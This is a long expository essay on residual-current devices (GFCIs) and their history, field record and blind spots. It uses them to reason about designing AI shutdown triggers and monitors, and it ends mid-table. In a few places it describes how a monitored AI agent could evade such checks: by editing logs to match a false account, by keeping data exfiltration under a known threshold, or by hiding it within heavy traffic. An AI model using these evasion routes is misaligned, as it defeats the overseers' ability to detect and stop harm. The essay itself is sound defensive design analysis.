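# Residual-current devices as a model for AI shutdown triggers

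## How a residual-current device works, and what an AI shutdown trigger is

A residual-current device (RCD) is a switch that disconnects an electrical circuit when the current going out and the current coming back differ by more than a set amount. In North America it is called a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI). Electricians fit it in fuse boxes, sockets and extension leads, mainly to cut off an electric shock before it kills. It works with no information about what has gone wrong and almost none about what the circuit is powering.

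People who run AI systems face a related problem, which is deciding when to stop a system whose work varies so much that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. A shutdown trigger modeled on the RCD would compare two measurements that ought to agree and stop the system when they no longer do. No published work seems to develop this comparison at length. The electrical side draws on about a century of engineering, but the AI side is mostly inference, and its value depends on which features make the RCD effective.

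### One magnetic core, two currents

A mains appliance has two working wires. The line conductor (the "live" or "hot" wire) brings current from the supply, and the neutral conductor takes it back. Mains current alternates, so its direction reverses many times a second, but at any instant the current flowing in along one wire equals the current flowing out along the other.

*The RCD Handbook* (2020), a guide from BEAMA, the British trade association for electrical manufacturers, explains the principle using a central-heating system. A pump sends water from the boiler to the radiators, and the same amount returns if the pipes don't leak. If flow detectors on the outgoing and return pipes are connected to a valve, the valve can close whenever less water returns than went out, without anyone having to find or measure the leak.

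The electrical version subtracts one current from the other magnetically. The line and neutral conductors both pass through a ring-shaped magnetic core, and because their currents run in opposite directions, the magnetic fields they produce in the ring oppose each other. When the currents are equal, the fields cancel, and the sensing coil, a separate winding on the ring, produces no voltage. If some current leaks out of the circuit, the neutral carries less than the line, and part of the line's field remains. That field alternates with the mains, and a changing field induces a voltage in the coil. The voltage drives a small current into a sensitive relay or an electronic switch, which releases a mechanism that opens the contacts.

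The line current is i_L and the returning neutral current is i_N. The field in the core is proportional to i_L − i_N, and the coil's voltage is proportional to how fast that difference changes. The two currents are the *channels* of the comparison, and their difference is the *residual*. The device acts, or *trips*, when the size of the residual reaches a *threshold*.

Both wires pass through one core, which subtracts their currents before anything measures them, so the sensing coil responds only to the small difference. Two separate ammeters, each accurate to one per cent, could each be wrong by 100 mA on a 10 A load, and the leak that matters may be only 30 mA.

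Every RCD also has a test button. It connects a resistor between the line wire on the appliance side of the core and the neutral wire on the supply side, so that a little current bypasses the core on its way back. This creates a real residual current without a fault, and a working device trips. BEAMA recommends testing the device at least every six months.

### Why the currents match whatever the appliance does

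Electric charge is conserved, so it cannot appear or vanish between two points. It also does not build up inside an appliance such as a toaster. If the neutral wire is the only way out, all the charge that enters through the line wire must leave through the neutral.

A heater converts electrical energy into heat, but all the charge that flows in also flows out, so it is misleading to say that an appliance "uses" current. A washing machine may draw a large current while it heats water, a small one while it soaks the clothes and a fluctuating one while it spins. Throughout, the neutral current changes with the line current.

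For this reason, the designer of an RCD needs no model of the appliance. The device doesn't store examples of normal and abnormal appliances or learn a household's habits. However, BEAMA tells installers to choose the type of RCD according to the electronics in the load, because some equipment can add direct current to the residual current, and direct current can make the wrong type less sensitive.

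### Ten amps out, 9.97 back

Suppose a heater with a broken casing draws 9.97 A from a 230 V supply, and someone standing on damp ground touches a live part. A current of 30 mA (0.03 A) flows through the person into the earth. The line wire now carries 10.00 A, the heater's current plus the person's, while the neutral carries the heater's 9.97 A. The residual current is the difference, 10.00 − 9.97 = 0.03 A.

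A fuse carries the whole line current and melts when the total is too high. The accident has raised that total by only 0.3 per cent, which leaves it well within the normal range of a 13 A plug. No adjustment of the fuse would help, because one sensitive enough to react to this person would have melted when the heater came on. The National Bureau of Standards reported in its 1976 *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage for Protection Against Hazardous Shock* that the fuse or breaker on most US household circuits does not act until the current passes 15 or 20 A.

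The RCD's coil responds only to the 0.03 A, so a device rated at 30 mA trips. It would also trip if the heater were drawing 2 A, or if the person were touching a lamp.

A current of 30 mA implies a resistance of about 7,700 ohms between the live part and the earth, which is plausible for dry skin. BEAMA puts the resistance of the inside of the body at roughly 1,000 ohms and that of the skin at up to several thousand more. Wet or broken skin loses most of its resistance, and in the worst case 230 mA flows. Even then the line current is only 10.2 A, which doesn't blow the fuse.

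### Ratings, trip times and the heart

In Europe, the usual rating for a device that protects people is 30 mA. BEAMA says such a device must disconnect within 300 milliseconds at 30 mA and within 40 milliseconds at 150 mA. The time limit is shorter for larger faults because the danger to the heart depends on both current and duration.

The danger is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping, and from which people rarely recover without immediate treatment. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Electrical hazards*, a French engineering reference that draws on the international standard, puts the fibrillation threshold at around 500 mA for a 30-millisecond shock, 300 mA for 50 milliseconds and 30 mA for a full second. At the RCD's limits, a 30 mA shock ends after 0.3 seconds, well short of the one-second threshold. A worst-case shock of 230 mA ends within 40 milliseconds,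 which is also below the threshold, but by a smaller margin. These thresholds are approximate because, as the National Bureau of Standards notes, researchers can't run fibrillation experiments on people and so extrapolated from animals.

American devices trip at about 5 mA. Underwriters' Laboratories, the US testing organisation, ties the permitted time to the current by a formula:

T = (20 / I)^1.43

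where T is in seconds and I is the fault current in milliamperes. At 264 mA, the top of the range, the formula allows 25 milliseconds. At 30 mA it allows a little over half a second, and at 5 mA about seven seconds. The 25 milliseconds that Teschler, in *Ground-fault interrupters*, gives as the requirement for any leak above the trip level therefore fits only the large faults. OSHA's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator, words it more carefully: the device acts in "as little as" a fortieth of a second.

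The two thresholds, 5 mA and 30 mA, protect against different dangers. At around 10 mA, current through the forearm clamps the hand shut and the victim cannot let go. The National Bureau of Standards puts the safe limit at 9 mA for men and 6 mA for women, with no reliable figure for children. The 5 mA threshold is below these limits, while the 30 mA threshold is above them and protects mainly the heart. A person with 25 mA passing through the chest may be in severe pain and struggling to breathe, yet a 30 mA device need not trip. Conservation of charge implies that the residual in a healthy circuit should be zero, but it doesn't determine how large a residual people should tolerate, and engineers on two continents chose different thresholds.

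The RCD limits how long a shock lasts, but neither device limits its size. The full current flows until the contacts open, so the person feels the shock.

### From forty amps to five milliamps

The principle is much older than the household device. Utilities protected high-voltage lines against leakage to earth from the 1920s, and the National Bureau of Standards gives the example of a 200 A breaker that engineers set to trip on faults of 20 to 40 A, a fine achievement at the time. *Electrical-Shock Prevention* (Morle, Trutt and Rufft, 1982), a study for the US Bureau of Mines, dates the core-balance transformer, the ring around all the conductors, to the 1930s. Such equipment saved cables and motors but was not sensitive enough to save a person, who can die from a current of 50 mA.

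Henri Rubin, an engineer at a Johannesburg firm, made the devices more sensitive in the 1950s. South African gold mines were wet and full of electrical machinery. Rubin's 1955 system tripped at 250 mA. By early 1956, a redesigned prototype, which used a magnetic amplifier to strengthen the signal from the core, tripped at 12.5 to 17.5 mA. After a woman died of an electric shock at home in the mining village of Stilfontein, the firm's 20 mA units went into a few hundred houses there in 1957 and 1958.

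Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, had spent years measuring the currents that people can bear. In 1961 (1962 according to the National Bureau of Standards), Dalziel and the Rucker company produced a transistorized version with a 5 mA threshold, the ancestor of the American GFCI. In *Transistorized ground-fault interrupter reduces shock hazard*, Dalziel (1970) listed four recognised ways of reducing the danger from shock: isolation, insulation, grounding and interruption. Dalziel called interruption by far the most radical. The other three try to keep current away from people, whereas an interrupter cuts off the current after an accident has begun.

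Over those forty years the comparison hardly changed. What improved was the ability to act on a small residual without acting on noise.

### Detection comes before diagnosis

Rain in an outdoor extension cable, cracked insulation on a heating element, or a hand on a live part can each cause 30 mA to leak to earth. The RCD trips in the same way for all three because it responds only to the size of the residual current. It can therefore detect that something is wrong, but it can't diagnose what is wrong or where.

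The householder looks for the fault after the RCD has cut the power. They switch off the circuits, reset the RCD and restore the circuits one at a time until it trips again, then unplug the appliances on the faulty circuit one by one. This may take an afternoon, but nobody is in danger meanwhile because the power is off. If the device had to work out the cause first, it would take far longer than 40 milliseconds to cut the power.

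Sometimes the device detects a fault before anyone is injured. If a faulty tool has a sound earth wire, current starts to leak when someone plugs it in, and OSHA notes that the GFCI then trips at once. If the earth wire is broken, the current has no path to earth until a person touches the tool, so the GFCI trips only after the shock has begun.

Because a residual-current device acts without a diagnosis, it also trips on harmless leaks. UCF's *Electrical Safety*, a chapter of a physics textbook, points out that the device trips even when the stray current is running safely down an intact earth wire, which forces a repair. The design assumes that current missing from the neutral has taken a dangerous route. This is a reasonable assumption in a house, where there is hardly ever a legitimate reason for current to go missing. Power companies relied on the same assumption in the 1950s, when they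 used a device that compared the two wires to catch customers who returned their current through the ground so that the meter would not register it.

Residual-current devices were harder to use in mines, where starting motors and charging long cables produced residual currents even when there was no fault. Morle and colleagues write that telling harmful changes in current from safe ones "has always been a problem". The usual remedy was to raise the threshold. By 1982 nearly all such devices in American mines needed more than 12 A to trip, about 240 times the current that can kill.

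Some accidents produce no residual current. Someone who touches line and neutral together completes the circuit as an appliance would, and the current returns through the neutral wire, so the RCD does not trip. This is called a *balanced fault*.

### The trigger and the switch

An AI shutdown trigger is the rule or signal that determines when to stop an AI system. The switch is the mechanism that then stops it, which could be a command that ends the running processes, the withdrawal of the passwords and keys an AI agent uses to act, or a breaker that cuts power to the servers.

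A household RCD puts the sensor and the switch in one box, which makes them easy to confuse. Industrial equipment separates them. BEAMA's catalogue of devices includes a residual current monitor, which detects an imbalance but cannot disconnect anything, and a modular type in which the sensing unit commands a separate breaker. Morle and colleagues complain that the "interrupters" in mines are really relays, since they only send a trip signal to another device. The two parts can also fail separately, because the signal may not reach a working breaker, or the breaker's contacts may stick when the signal arrives. A legislator who writes a bill requiring that an AI system can be shut down has asked for a switch, but must still decide what should operate it.

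One possible trigger is a person who watches the system and decides whether to shut it down. Another is a program that limits a single quantity, such as running time, money spent or data sent. Like a fuse, this program can miss a harmful act that barely changes the total. An agent that sends one stolen password out of a company during a day's ordinary traffic adds proportionally even less to the total than the person in the example added to the heater's 10 A. A third is a second AI model that reads what the first one writes and scores it for danger. It can catch a small act inside a large flow, but this depends on how well the second model recognizes danger, which an RCD doesn't need to do.

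A residual trigger would instead compare two channels. A monitor could rerun a model on the same input on a trusted machine and compare the outputs. Inspectors could compare a data centre's declared computing work with its electricity use, or an agent's account of its actions with an independent log.

Any such pair resembles line and neutral only if it has two properties, which are easy to confuse. Legitimate use must keep the two quantities equal, however much the use varies, and the dangerous event must make them unequal, as happens in the electrical circuit when current flows through a person to earth and bypasses the neutral. An AI system can have one property without the other. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, whatever the machines are computing. That balance is about as strict as the one in an RCD, but it would make a worthless trigger because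 a harmful computation turns electricity into heat exactly as a harmless one does. The amounts of text going into and out of a model lack the first property, since ordinary requests, such as summarising a book, constantly unbalance them.

Designing an AI shutdown trigger on the model of an RCD therefore requires identifying two flows in the AI system that should be equal during any legitimate work and would differ when the system does something else.

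## Theory: what comparing two measurements can and cannot detect

Engineers who build monitors for aircraft, power grids and factories call their subject fault detection and isolation. Isolation is the part of diagnosis that works out which component is to blame. In the simplest case, a monitor takes two measurements that ought to agree, x₁ and x₂, and subtracts one from the other:

r = x₁ − x₂

The monitor trips if |r| > τ, where r is the residual and τ (tau) is the threshold.

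Suppose both instruments measure the same true value T, with errors e₁ and e₂, and a leak f adds to the first channel only. Then x₁ = T + f + e₁ and x₂ = T + e₂, so

r = f + e₁ − e₂

Because T drops out, an RCD works equally well on a heater and a lamp. The same cancellation works in far more complicated equipment. *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* (Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues, 2014) presents a monitor for the instruments that sense a spacecraft's rotation and acceleration. The craft's true motion cancels out of the monitor's residuals, leaving only the instruments' errors.

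The monitor can trip when there is no fault or fail to trip when there is one. To prevent these errors, Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, requires that the residual stay small under every normal condition and become large for any fault above a certain size. Raising the threshold τ reduces false trips but lets larger faults go undetected.

When there is no second instrument, a calculation can take its place. The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, calls this analytic redundancy, which means finding the same quantity in two or more ways, one of which uses a mathematical model. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) writes the residual as r = y − ŷ, where y is a sensor's reading and ŷ is the model's prediction. An error in the model therefore produces a residual,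 just as a fault does. The RCD's "model" is a single equation, line current equals neutral current, which leaves very little room for modelling error.

### Two channels can disagree, but three can vote

If one altimeter reads 1,000 metres and another reads 1,100, the residual is −100 metres. The residual alone does not determine whether the first reads low or the second reads high.

With three altimeters, a monitor can compare every pair. If the second altimeter is faulty, it disagrees with both of the others, which still agree with each other. Zanetti and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle checked its instruments pair by pair in this way. Their own design uses four units and computes a residual for each. For the first unit it is

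ε₁ = (3y₁ − y₂ − y₃ − y₄) / √12

where y₁ to y₄ are the four readings. Suppose three units read 10.0 and the fourth reads 10.6. The fourth unit's residual is then about 0.52, and each of the others is about −0.17, so the largest residual points to the faulty unit. After one failure, three units remain and can still vote. After a second failure, the remaining pair can reveal a third but cannot show which unit has failed.

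A third sensor adds cost and serves mainly to outvote a faulty one. *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978) describes a calculation that replaced it on NASA's F-8, a research jet with computerised flight controls. The computer first compared the two sensors of each type. When they disagreed, it tested each against other kinds of instrument to find the faulty one. For example, the turn rates measured by one gyroscope, added up over time, should match the change in angle measured by another. Deckert later described a successful flight test program for the method in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*.

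An aircraft has to keep flying, so it must be able to identify which sensor is sound. A shutdown trigger doesn't have to do this where stopping is safe. The MIT course *6.033--Computer System Engineering* describes a similar rule called "pair and compare", in which a system takes two readings and, if they are not close, discards both and tries again. Two channels are therefore enough for an AI trigger where stopping is safe, but they would not be enough for a system that must keep running, such as one that controls a hospital's equipment, because somebody would have to decide at once which channel to believe.

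By Varga's rough count, detection generally needs more measurements than there are unknown disturbances, and telling every fault apart needs at least as many measurements as there are disturbances and faults combined. An RCD measures two currents and has one unknown disturbance, the current the appliance draws, so it can detect a leak. It would need at least three measurements to distinguish a leak through a person from a leak through a damp cable.

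### Three reasons to expect equality

The strongest reason to expect two measurements to agree is that the quantity they measure is conserved. Power engineers rely on this in differential relays, which compare the currents entering and leaving a generator, a transformer or another part of the grid. According to *Determining CT Requirements for Generator and Transformer Protective Relays* (2019), engineers assume any missing current is flowing into a fault. Thompson (2010), in *Percentage Restrained Differential, Percentage of What?*, calls this protection perfectly selective in theory, meaning that it responds to every fault between the sensors and ignores every fault outside them. It can therefore trip without a deliberate delay.

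Conservation applies to the total across all paths, but the sensors may not cover every path. Thompson gives the example of a small transformer inside the protected zone that supplies a substation's own equipment. If nobody meters it, its current looks like a leak. An unmetered network cable in a data centre would cause the same problem for anyone trying to balance the data going in and out.

Two computations or measurements of the same thing should agree because both should be right, not because a law of nature makes them equal. Examples are rerunning an AI model on a trusted machine and fitting two altimeters to one aircraft. If a fault changes one computer's answer, comparing the two answers reveals it. If both computers run the same faulty program, they give the same wrong answer, and the comparison does not detect the error.

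A third kind of comparison is between a report and a record. At closing time, a shopkeeper compares the sales on the till roll with the cash in the drawer. They should match because the staff are supposed to ring up every sale. If a cashier takes money from a sale already on the roll, the drawer comes up short, but if the cashier pockets the payment without ringing up the sale, the roll and the drawer still match.

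For an AI agent, the report might be its own account of what it did, and the record might be a log kept by separate software. A residual would then be evidence that the account is false or incomplete, not that the agent caused harm. An agent that deletes a customer database and reports the deletion truthfully produces no residual. The comparison also fails if the agent can edit the log, since it could then make the log match its account.

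### Two ammeters and one core

Conservation of charge guarantees that the currents in a healthy circuit are equal, but not that two meters will show equal readings. Take two separate ammeters on a circuit carrying 10 A. Each has a random error with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.5 per cent, or 50 mA, and the two errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel on average, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

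√(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 mA

A 30 mA leak could kill someone, but it is less than half the typical error in the difference. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 30 mA threshold will trip a healthy circuit on about two checks in three. Reducing false trips to 1 in 10,000 checks requires a threshold of about 275 mA. At that setting, a real 30 mA leak causes a trip on only about 3 checks in 10,000.

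Real installations have the same problem. In high-voltage systems, engineers often put a separate measuring transformer on each conductor and add up the outputs. Electrical Engineering Portal's *Current sensors as the eyes of RCD* (2017) advises that with transformers of the 5 per cent accuracy class, the threshold should be at least 10 per cent of their rated current. On a 10 A circuit, that would be 1 A. The article concludes that this arrangement cannot be made sensitive enough to protect people.

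The RCD avoids the problem because the flux in its core already reflects only the difference between the two currents (Schneider Electric, *Earth Fault Protection*, 2022). If the coil's response is off by 5 per cent, a 30 mA leak reads as 28.5 or 31.5 mA, and a healthy circuit still reads zero. A GE relay manual recommends a single core for very sensitive earth-fault protection because it eliminates the false current that slight mismatches between separate transformers can cause.

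The magnetic fields in the core do not cancel perfectly. If the wires are off-centre in the ring, or bend sharply near it, a heavy current can leave some stray field and trip the device. According to Electrical Engineering Portal, the current can reach 50,000 times the threshold without tripping the device if the wires are centred, the ring is oversized and a magnetic sleeve is fitted. At that ratio, a 30 mA device could monitor a circuit carrying 1,500 A.

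Varga measures this kind of improvement with the *fault-to-noise gap*, which is how strongly the residual responds to the least visible fault divided by how strongly it responds to noise. The smallest fault a monitor can detect is the size of the noise divided by this gap. A better way of forming the residual increases the gap, but moving the threshold doesn't change it. Chow and Willsky make a similar point in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, where they separate generating residuals from making decisions about them and try to make the generation step robust.

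### When shared errors help and when they hurt

The calculation for the two ammeters assumed independent errors. If the errors tend to move together, the typical error in the difference is

σ_r = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two meters and ρ (rho) is their correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always move together. With 50 mA on each meter, the result is 71 mA at ρ = 0, about 7 mA at ρ = 0.99 and zero at ρ = 1. Putting both wires through one core has the same effect as perfect correlation. Thompson notices a weaker version of this in power grids, where errors in the transformers on the incoming side tend to cancel errors on the outgoing side.

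An RCD detects a real difference between two currents, and measurement error is a nuisance to be cancelled. It therefore doesn't need two independent channels, and separate ones would make it worse. A monitor that compares two computations of the same thing is meant to detect the errors themselves. If both computations make the same error, subtracting one result from the other cancels it, and the monitor misses it.

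Suppose each of two computers gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong together once in 10,000 runs, and even then their answers will seldom match. Now suppose that one error in ten has a cause that produces the same error in both computers, such as a bug in shared software. Both are then wrong about 11 times in 10,000 runs, and their answers nearly always agree. A *common-cause failure* of this kind can undo most of the benefit of a second channel while the two channels still agree.

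Voting doesn't solve this, since two sensors with the same fault will outvote a sound one. Zanetti and colleagues assume that only one of their units fails at a time and acknowledge that this may be a limitation. Deckert and colleagues were concerned that heat could affect two sensors in the same part of the aircraft in the same way. Because such sensors would never disagree, the computer also tested the sensors against other kinds of instrument at regular intervals, without waiting for a disagreement.

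The independence of two AI models has to be measured, not assumed, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Running the same model on two machines gives a narrower kind of independence. Comparing the two can reveal tampering with one machine, but not a flaw in the model, because both machines would have it.

The RCD's single core has a drawback. If the coil breaks, the device registers zero whatever happens, and there is no second channel to reveal the fault. The test button is there to find such failures.

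### Thresholds that grow with the flow

Where engineers do have to use separate sensors, the healthy residual usually grows with the current. A fixed threshold high enough for the busiest hour would be needlessly insensitive at night. Relays for large transformers therefore use a rule called percentage restraint, or percentage bias:

trip if |r| > τ₀ and |r| > kF

Here F is the current flowing through the equipment, k is a chosen percentage, and τ₀ is a minimum that prevents trips when the current is too small for the sensors to measure reliably.

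Thompson calculates k for a transformer by adding up everything that could unbalance a healthy one. The current that magnetizes the core accounts for 4 per cent, the sensors for 3, and the relay's own measuring error for 5. Adjustable windings, which change the ratio between the incoming and outgoing currents, add 5 per cent for manual adjustment and 10 for automatic adjustment, bringing the total to 27. If the engineer finds out the actual manual setting and shows that the sensors are accurate to 1 per cent, the total falls to 20. Knowing the healthy equipment more exactly therefore improves k without new hardware.

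Some of these allowances cover real differences in current, not errors. The magnetizing current flows in and not out again, but it is harmless. Thompson also warns that a percentage worked out for steady conditions won't cover a sensor that briefly saturates, which means its iron core cannot carry any more magnetic flux. Saturation is most likely when a fault elsewhere on the grid sends a very large current through healthy equipment.

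Timing errors grow with the flow too. Zanetti and colleagues include an error for readings that are not quite simultaneous, equal to the delay multiplied by the quantity's rate of change. If two counters on a data link carrying one gigabyte per second take their readings a tenth of a second apart, their totals differ by 100 megabytes even if no data is missing. The RCD avoids this error because the two currents oppose each other in the core at the same instant.

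With a percentage threshold, a fault of fixed size becomes harder to detect as the flow increases. A monitor that allowed a 1 per cent mismatch between an AI system's declared and measured network traffic would miss up to 100 megabytes on a day with 10 gigabytes of traffic, and up to 100 gigabytes on a day with 10 terabytes. Someone could therefore smuggle out more data undetected by waiting for a day with heavy traffic or by generating the extra traffic themselves.

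A faulty channel can also raise its own threshold if the monitor sets F to that channel's reading. Zanetti and colleagues, whose error estimates depend on the measured motion, guard against this by taking the motion from the unit whose reading is closest to the average. They assume that the faulty unit is an outlier.

### Adding up small residuals

A leak that stays below the threshold never causes a trip in a monitor that considers each reading separately, even if it continues for a year. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

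S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + r_n − k)

At each reading, the monitor adds the new residual r_n to a running total and subtracts a small allowance k, which here is a fixed amount, not a percentage. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. The monitor trips when the total exceeds a limit h. A second total, which uses the residual with its sign reversed, detects shifts in the other direction.

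Suppose the residual is normally around zero and a small fault raises it to 1. A threshold of 4 on single readings won't catch this. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, the running total rises by 0.5 at each reading and passes the limit on the eleventh. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software documentation page, recommends the method for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. It cites a 1976 result by Lucas that a cumulative test designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects such a shift about four times as fast as a test on single readings. In a simulated example from JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, the process shifts at the 36th group of measurements and the test detects it at the 43rd.

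Deckert and colleagues used a related method to decide which of two sensors had failed. After each reading, the computer updated a total that weighed the evidence for a fault of a specified size against the evidence for no fault. A reading closer to the suspected fault than to zero moved the total toward the limit for declaring a failure, and a reading closer to zero moved it toward the limit for clearing the sensor. The computer kept taking readings until the total crossed one of these limits.

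All these methods take longer in exchange for greater sensitivity. For instance, averaging the readings of the two ammeters divides their random error by the square root of the number of readings. To catch a 30 mA leak 95 per cent of the time, with a false-trip rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor would have to average about 170 independent readings. At one reading per cycle of 50 Hz mains, that takes 3.4 seconds, more than ten times the 300 milliseconds a European RCD is allowed for tripping at that current. A delay of several readings might be acceptable for slow harms, such as an agent that sends out a little more data each day than it declares.

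Averaging more readings reduces only random error. If one ammeter always reads 0.5 per cent high, the error at 10 A stays at 50 mA even after a million readings. A cumulative sum will eventually trip on this offset unless k, the allowance subtracted from each difference, is larger than the offset. With k set that high, a leak smaller than k minus the offset can continue undetected indefinitely, and an intelligent adversary who knows k can keep its leak below that limit.

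### A million checks a day

A false-trip rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low, but a busy AI service might run a million checks a day, one for each request or each action by an agent. The expected number of false trips is then

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a day

If a monitor triggers a hundred harmless shutdowns a day and always catches the one real fault that occurs each day, only about one trip in 101 is real. An operator who sees that many false alarms has little reason to take the next shutdown seriously.

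To have just one false trip a year, the service needs a rate of about 1 in 365 million. If the noise follows a bell curve, this means raising the threshold by about half, from 3.9 to about 6 standard deviations. That increase is modest, but it is enough only if the bell curve is accurate six standard deviations from the centre, where hardly anyone has data. Extreme values are often more common in practice than the curve predicts.

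Another option is to require repeated evidence before stopping. Zanetti and colleagues' monitor counts how many of a sensor's recent readings have exceeded the threshold. It puts the sensor on probation at a moderate count and treats it as failed at a higher one. If the service stopped only after two excessive residuals in a row, and false ones were independent, the false-trip rate would fall to 1 in 100 million checks, or one every hundred days. False residuals usually aren't independent, because whatever disturbed one reading is still there for the next. The rule would also miss a harmful act that is over after one check.

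### Faults that leave no residual

A fault that adds the same amount f to both channels gives

r = (T + f) − (T + f) = 0

This is the general form of the balanced fault. The electrical example is a person touching line and neutral together. The difference between the two measurements is zero, which is never greater than the threshold τ, so the monitor will not trip however low τ is set. With noisy instruments, lowering τ produces more false trips, but these are no more likely during the fault than at any other time.

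Varga's condition for detecting a fault in a system without noise makes this precise. It compares how different events change the pair of measurements (line, neutral). An extra ampere drawn by the appliance changes them by (1, 1), and an extra ampere leaking to earth from the line wire changes them by (1, 0). No multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, 0), so a monitor can distinguish the leak from ordinary use. But an ampere through someone who touches both wires also changes the measurements by (1, 1). If that person draws current as an appliance might, no processing of these two currents can distinguish the person from a change in the load.

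Replaying an AI model has the same limit. If a model writes instructions for a weapon because its training left it prone to do so, a trusted machine running the same model on the same input will produce the same instructions. The outputs match because both channels are accurate, so even perfect instruments would miss this kind of balanced fault. This differs from a common-cause failure, in which both channels are inaccurate in the same way and a better instrument could correct the error. To catch the weapon instructions, the monitor would need another measurement that the harmful content does change, such as a separate judgement of what the text says.

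## The field record of residual-current devices

Residual-current devices have been in homes for about fifty years, long enough to build up a record of how they behave outside the laboratory.

### What the death statistics can support

The United States began to require GFCIs at outdoor sockets in 1971 and in bathrooms in 1975, and later extended the rule to garages, kitchens and basements. According to ESFI, an American electrical-safety foundation, 1,224 people in the country died by electrocution in 1975, 562 of them in accidents involving consumer products. By 2020 those yearly figures had fallen to 249 and 40, while the number of homes with GFCIs had grown from 13 million to about 75 million.

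ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* estimates that consumer-product electrocutions would be 1,118 per cent higher without the GFCI rules. That would be about 500 deaths a year, roughly the average for the 1970s, so the estimate implies that the GFCI caused the entire fall since then.

Part of the fall comes from a change in how deaths were counted. ESFI's consumer-product figure drops from 180 in 2001 to 60 in 2002. Before 2002, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had access to fewer than half of the death certificates, and they assumed that an electrocution in a home, on a farm or at a sports ground involved a consumer product. From 2002 they could read nearly all the certificates and judge each case. *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hnatov, 2009) gives 180 deaths for 2002 by the old method and 60 by the new one. The staff have since revised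 their rules again. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) puts the 2020 figure at 90, more than twice ESFI's 40.

This break does not affect the figures for 1975 to 2000, when consumer-product electrocutions in ESFI's table fell by 73 per cent. All other electrocutions, many of them at work or on power lines, fell by 62 per cent, although a GFCI in a bathroom could have prevented hardly any of them. Some building sites adopted GFCIs too, but much of this fall probably came from other changes, such as better-insulated tools and safer working practices, some of which will also have saved people at home.

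From 1987, a voluntary US standard called for hair dryers to have protection in case they fell into water. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) compares death rates before and after, allowing for the number of dryers in use and the number of homes with GFCIs. The estimated reduction is 96.6 per cent, or about 280 deaths prevented by 2007. Some dryers meet the standard with an interrupter in the plug that works much as a GFCI does, so the residual-current principle may account for part of the reduction. But anyone who simply charted national deaths against the number of homes with GFCIs would wrongly attribute the whole reduction to the household GFCIs.

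A more direct method is to examine each death and judge whether a GFCI would have prevented it. Karels (2003), in the CPSC memo *Economic Considerations*, relied on such a review of the 1999 cases. In about 53 per cent of them, a GFCI would not have helped or newer wiring rules had already dealt with the problem. For the other 47 per cent, Karels used a 1982 estimate by Underwriters' Laboratories that GFCIs prevent 81 to 95 per cent of deaths. At 196 deaths a year, more GFCIs might therefore save 75 to 88 people annually. The figure of 196 comes from the old counting method, so both it and the estimate of lives saved are probably too high.

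Anyone who installs an AI shutdown trigger will have the same difficulty. If incidents then become rarer, it will be hard to find a comparison that separates the trigger's effect from that of better models or stricter access rules.

### Faults that a healthy device misses

A residual-current device does not detect a shock from line to neutral, because the currents in the two conductors still match. It also misses shocks from fractal wood burning, in which hobbyists use high voltage, often from the transformer of a dismantled microwave oven, to burn branching patterns into wood. Hanway and colleagues found this practice in 65 of the 410 consumer-product electrocutions reported to CPSC from 2011 to 2020, and all 65 occurred in 2016 or later. A transformer transfers energy between two coils through a magnetic field, so the current through the victim circulates only on the output side, and line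 and neutral still match on the household side. For an AI shutdown trigger that compares two records, the corresponding question is which harms a system could do entirely through permitted, correctly logged actions, since the records would still agree.

Overloads also leave the currents equal. Too many heaters on one circuit can overheat the cable even though all the current returns through the neutral. BEAMA therefore says that a plain RCD must always have a fuse or circuit breaker alongside it, and manufacturers also sell units that combine the two. A designer of AI triggers would have to decide which fixed limits to use alongside a residual check, such as limits on spending or running time.

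Chargers, computers and variable-speed motors convert alternating current to direct current, and a fault inside them can leak some of the direct current to earth. A steady current produces a steady magnetic field, which induces no voltage in the sensing coil. The field also magnetizes the device's core, and if the core saturates, it can no longer respond properly to an alternating leak. So one faulty charger can disable the protection for everything else on the circuit without any outward sign.

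Manufacturers have responded with several types of device. Type AC detects only ordinary alternating leakage. Type A also detects pulsing direct current, type F handles the mixed frequencies from some motor controls, and type B adds smooth direct current. For electric-vehicle charging, the UK wiring rules forbid type AC and require either type B or type A with a separate direct-current detector. According to BEAMA, the detector's 6 mA limit is meant to keep a type A device further up the circuit working. An AI monitor might likewise lose sensitivity because of some new but legitimate kind of work, and it is unclear how its operators would find out.

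A broken neutral can disable an electronic RCD, which draws the power for its amplifier and trip coil from the circuit it protects. If the neutral breaks on the supply side, the appliances stop and the circuit seems dead, but the line wire is still live. Someone who touches it may get a shock, and the RCD has no power to trip. Some models have an extra earth connection to keep them working, and some portable ones open their contacts whenever the supply fails. A purely electromechanical RCD avoids the problem because the residual current provides the energy for the trip. An AI trigger could fail in a similar way if it relies on the same power, network or passwords as the system it monitors, so its designers would have to decide whether losing these should stop the system or leave it running.

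### Devices that had stopped working

A new device has all these blind spots. Others develop with age, and surveys of installed devices in three countries indicate roughly how often.

| Survey | Devices tested | Not working |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, published 2009 | 966 | 7.1% |
| United States, 1999–2000, sockets | 2,527 | 8.3% |
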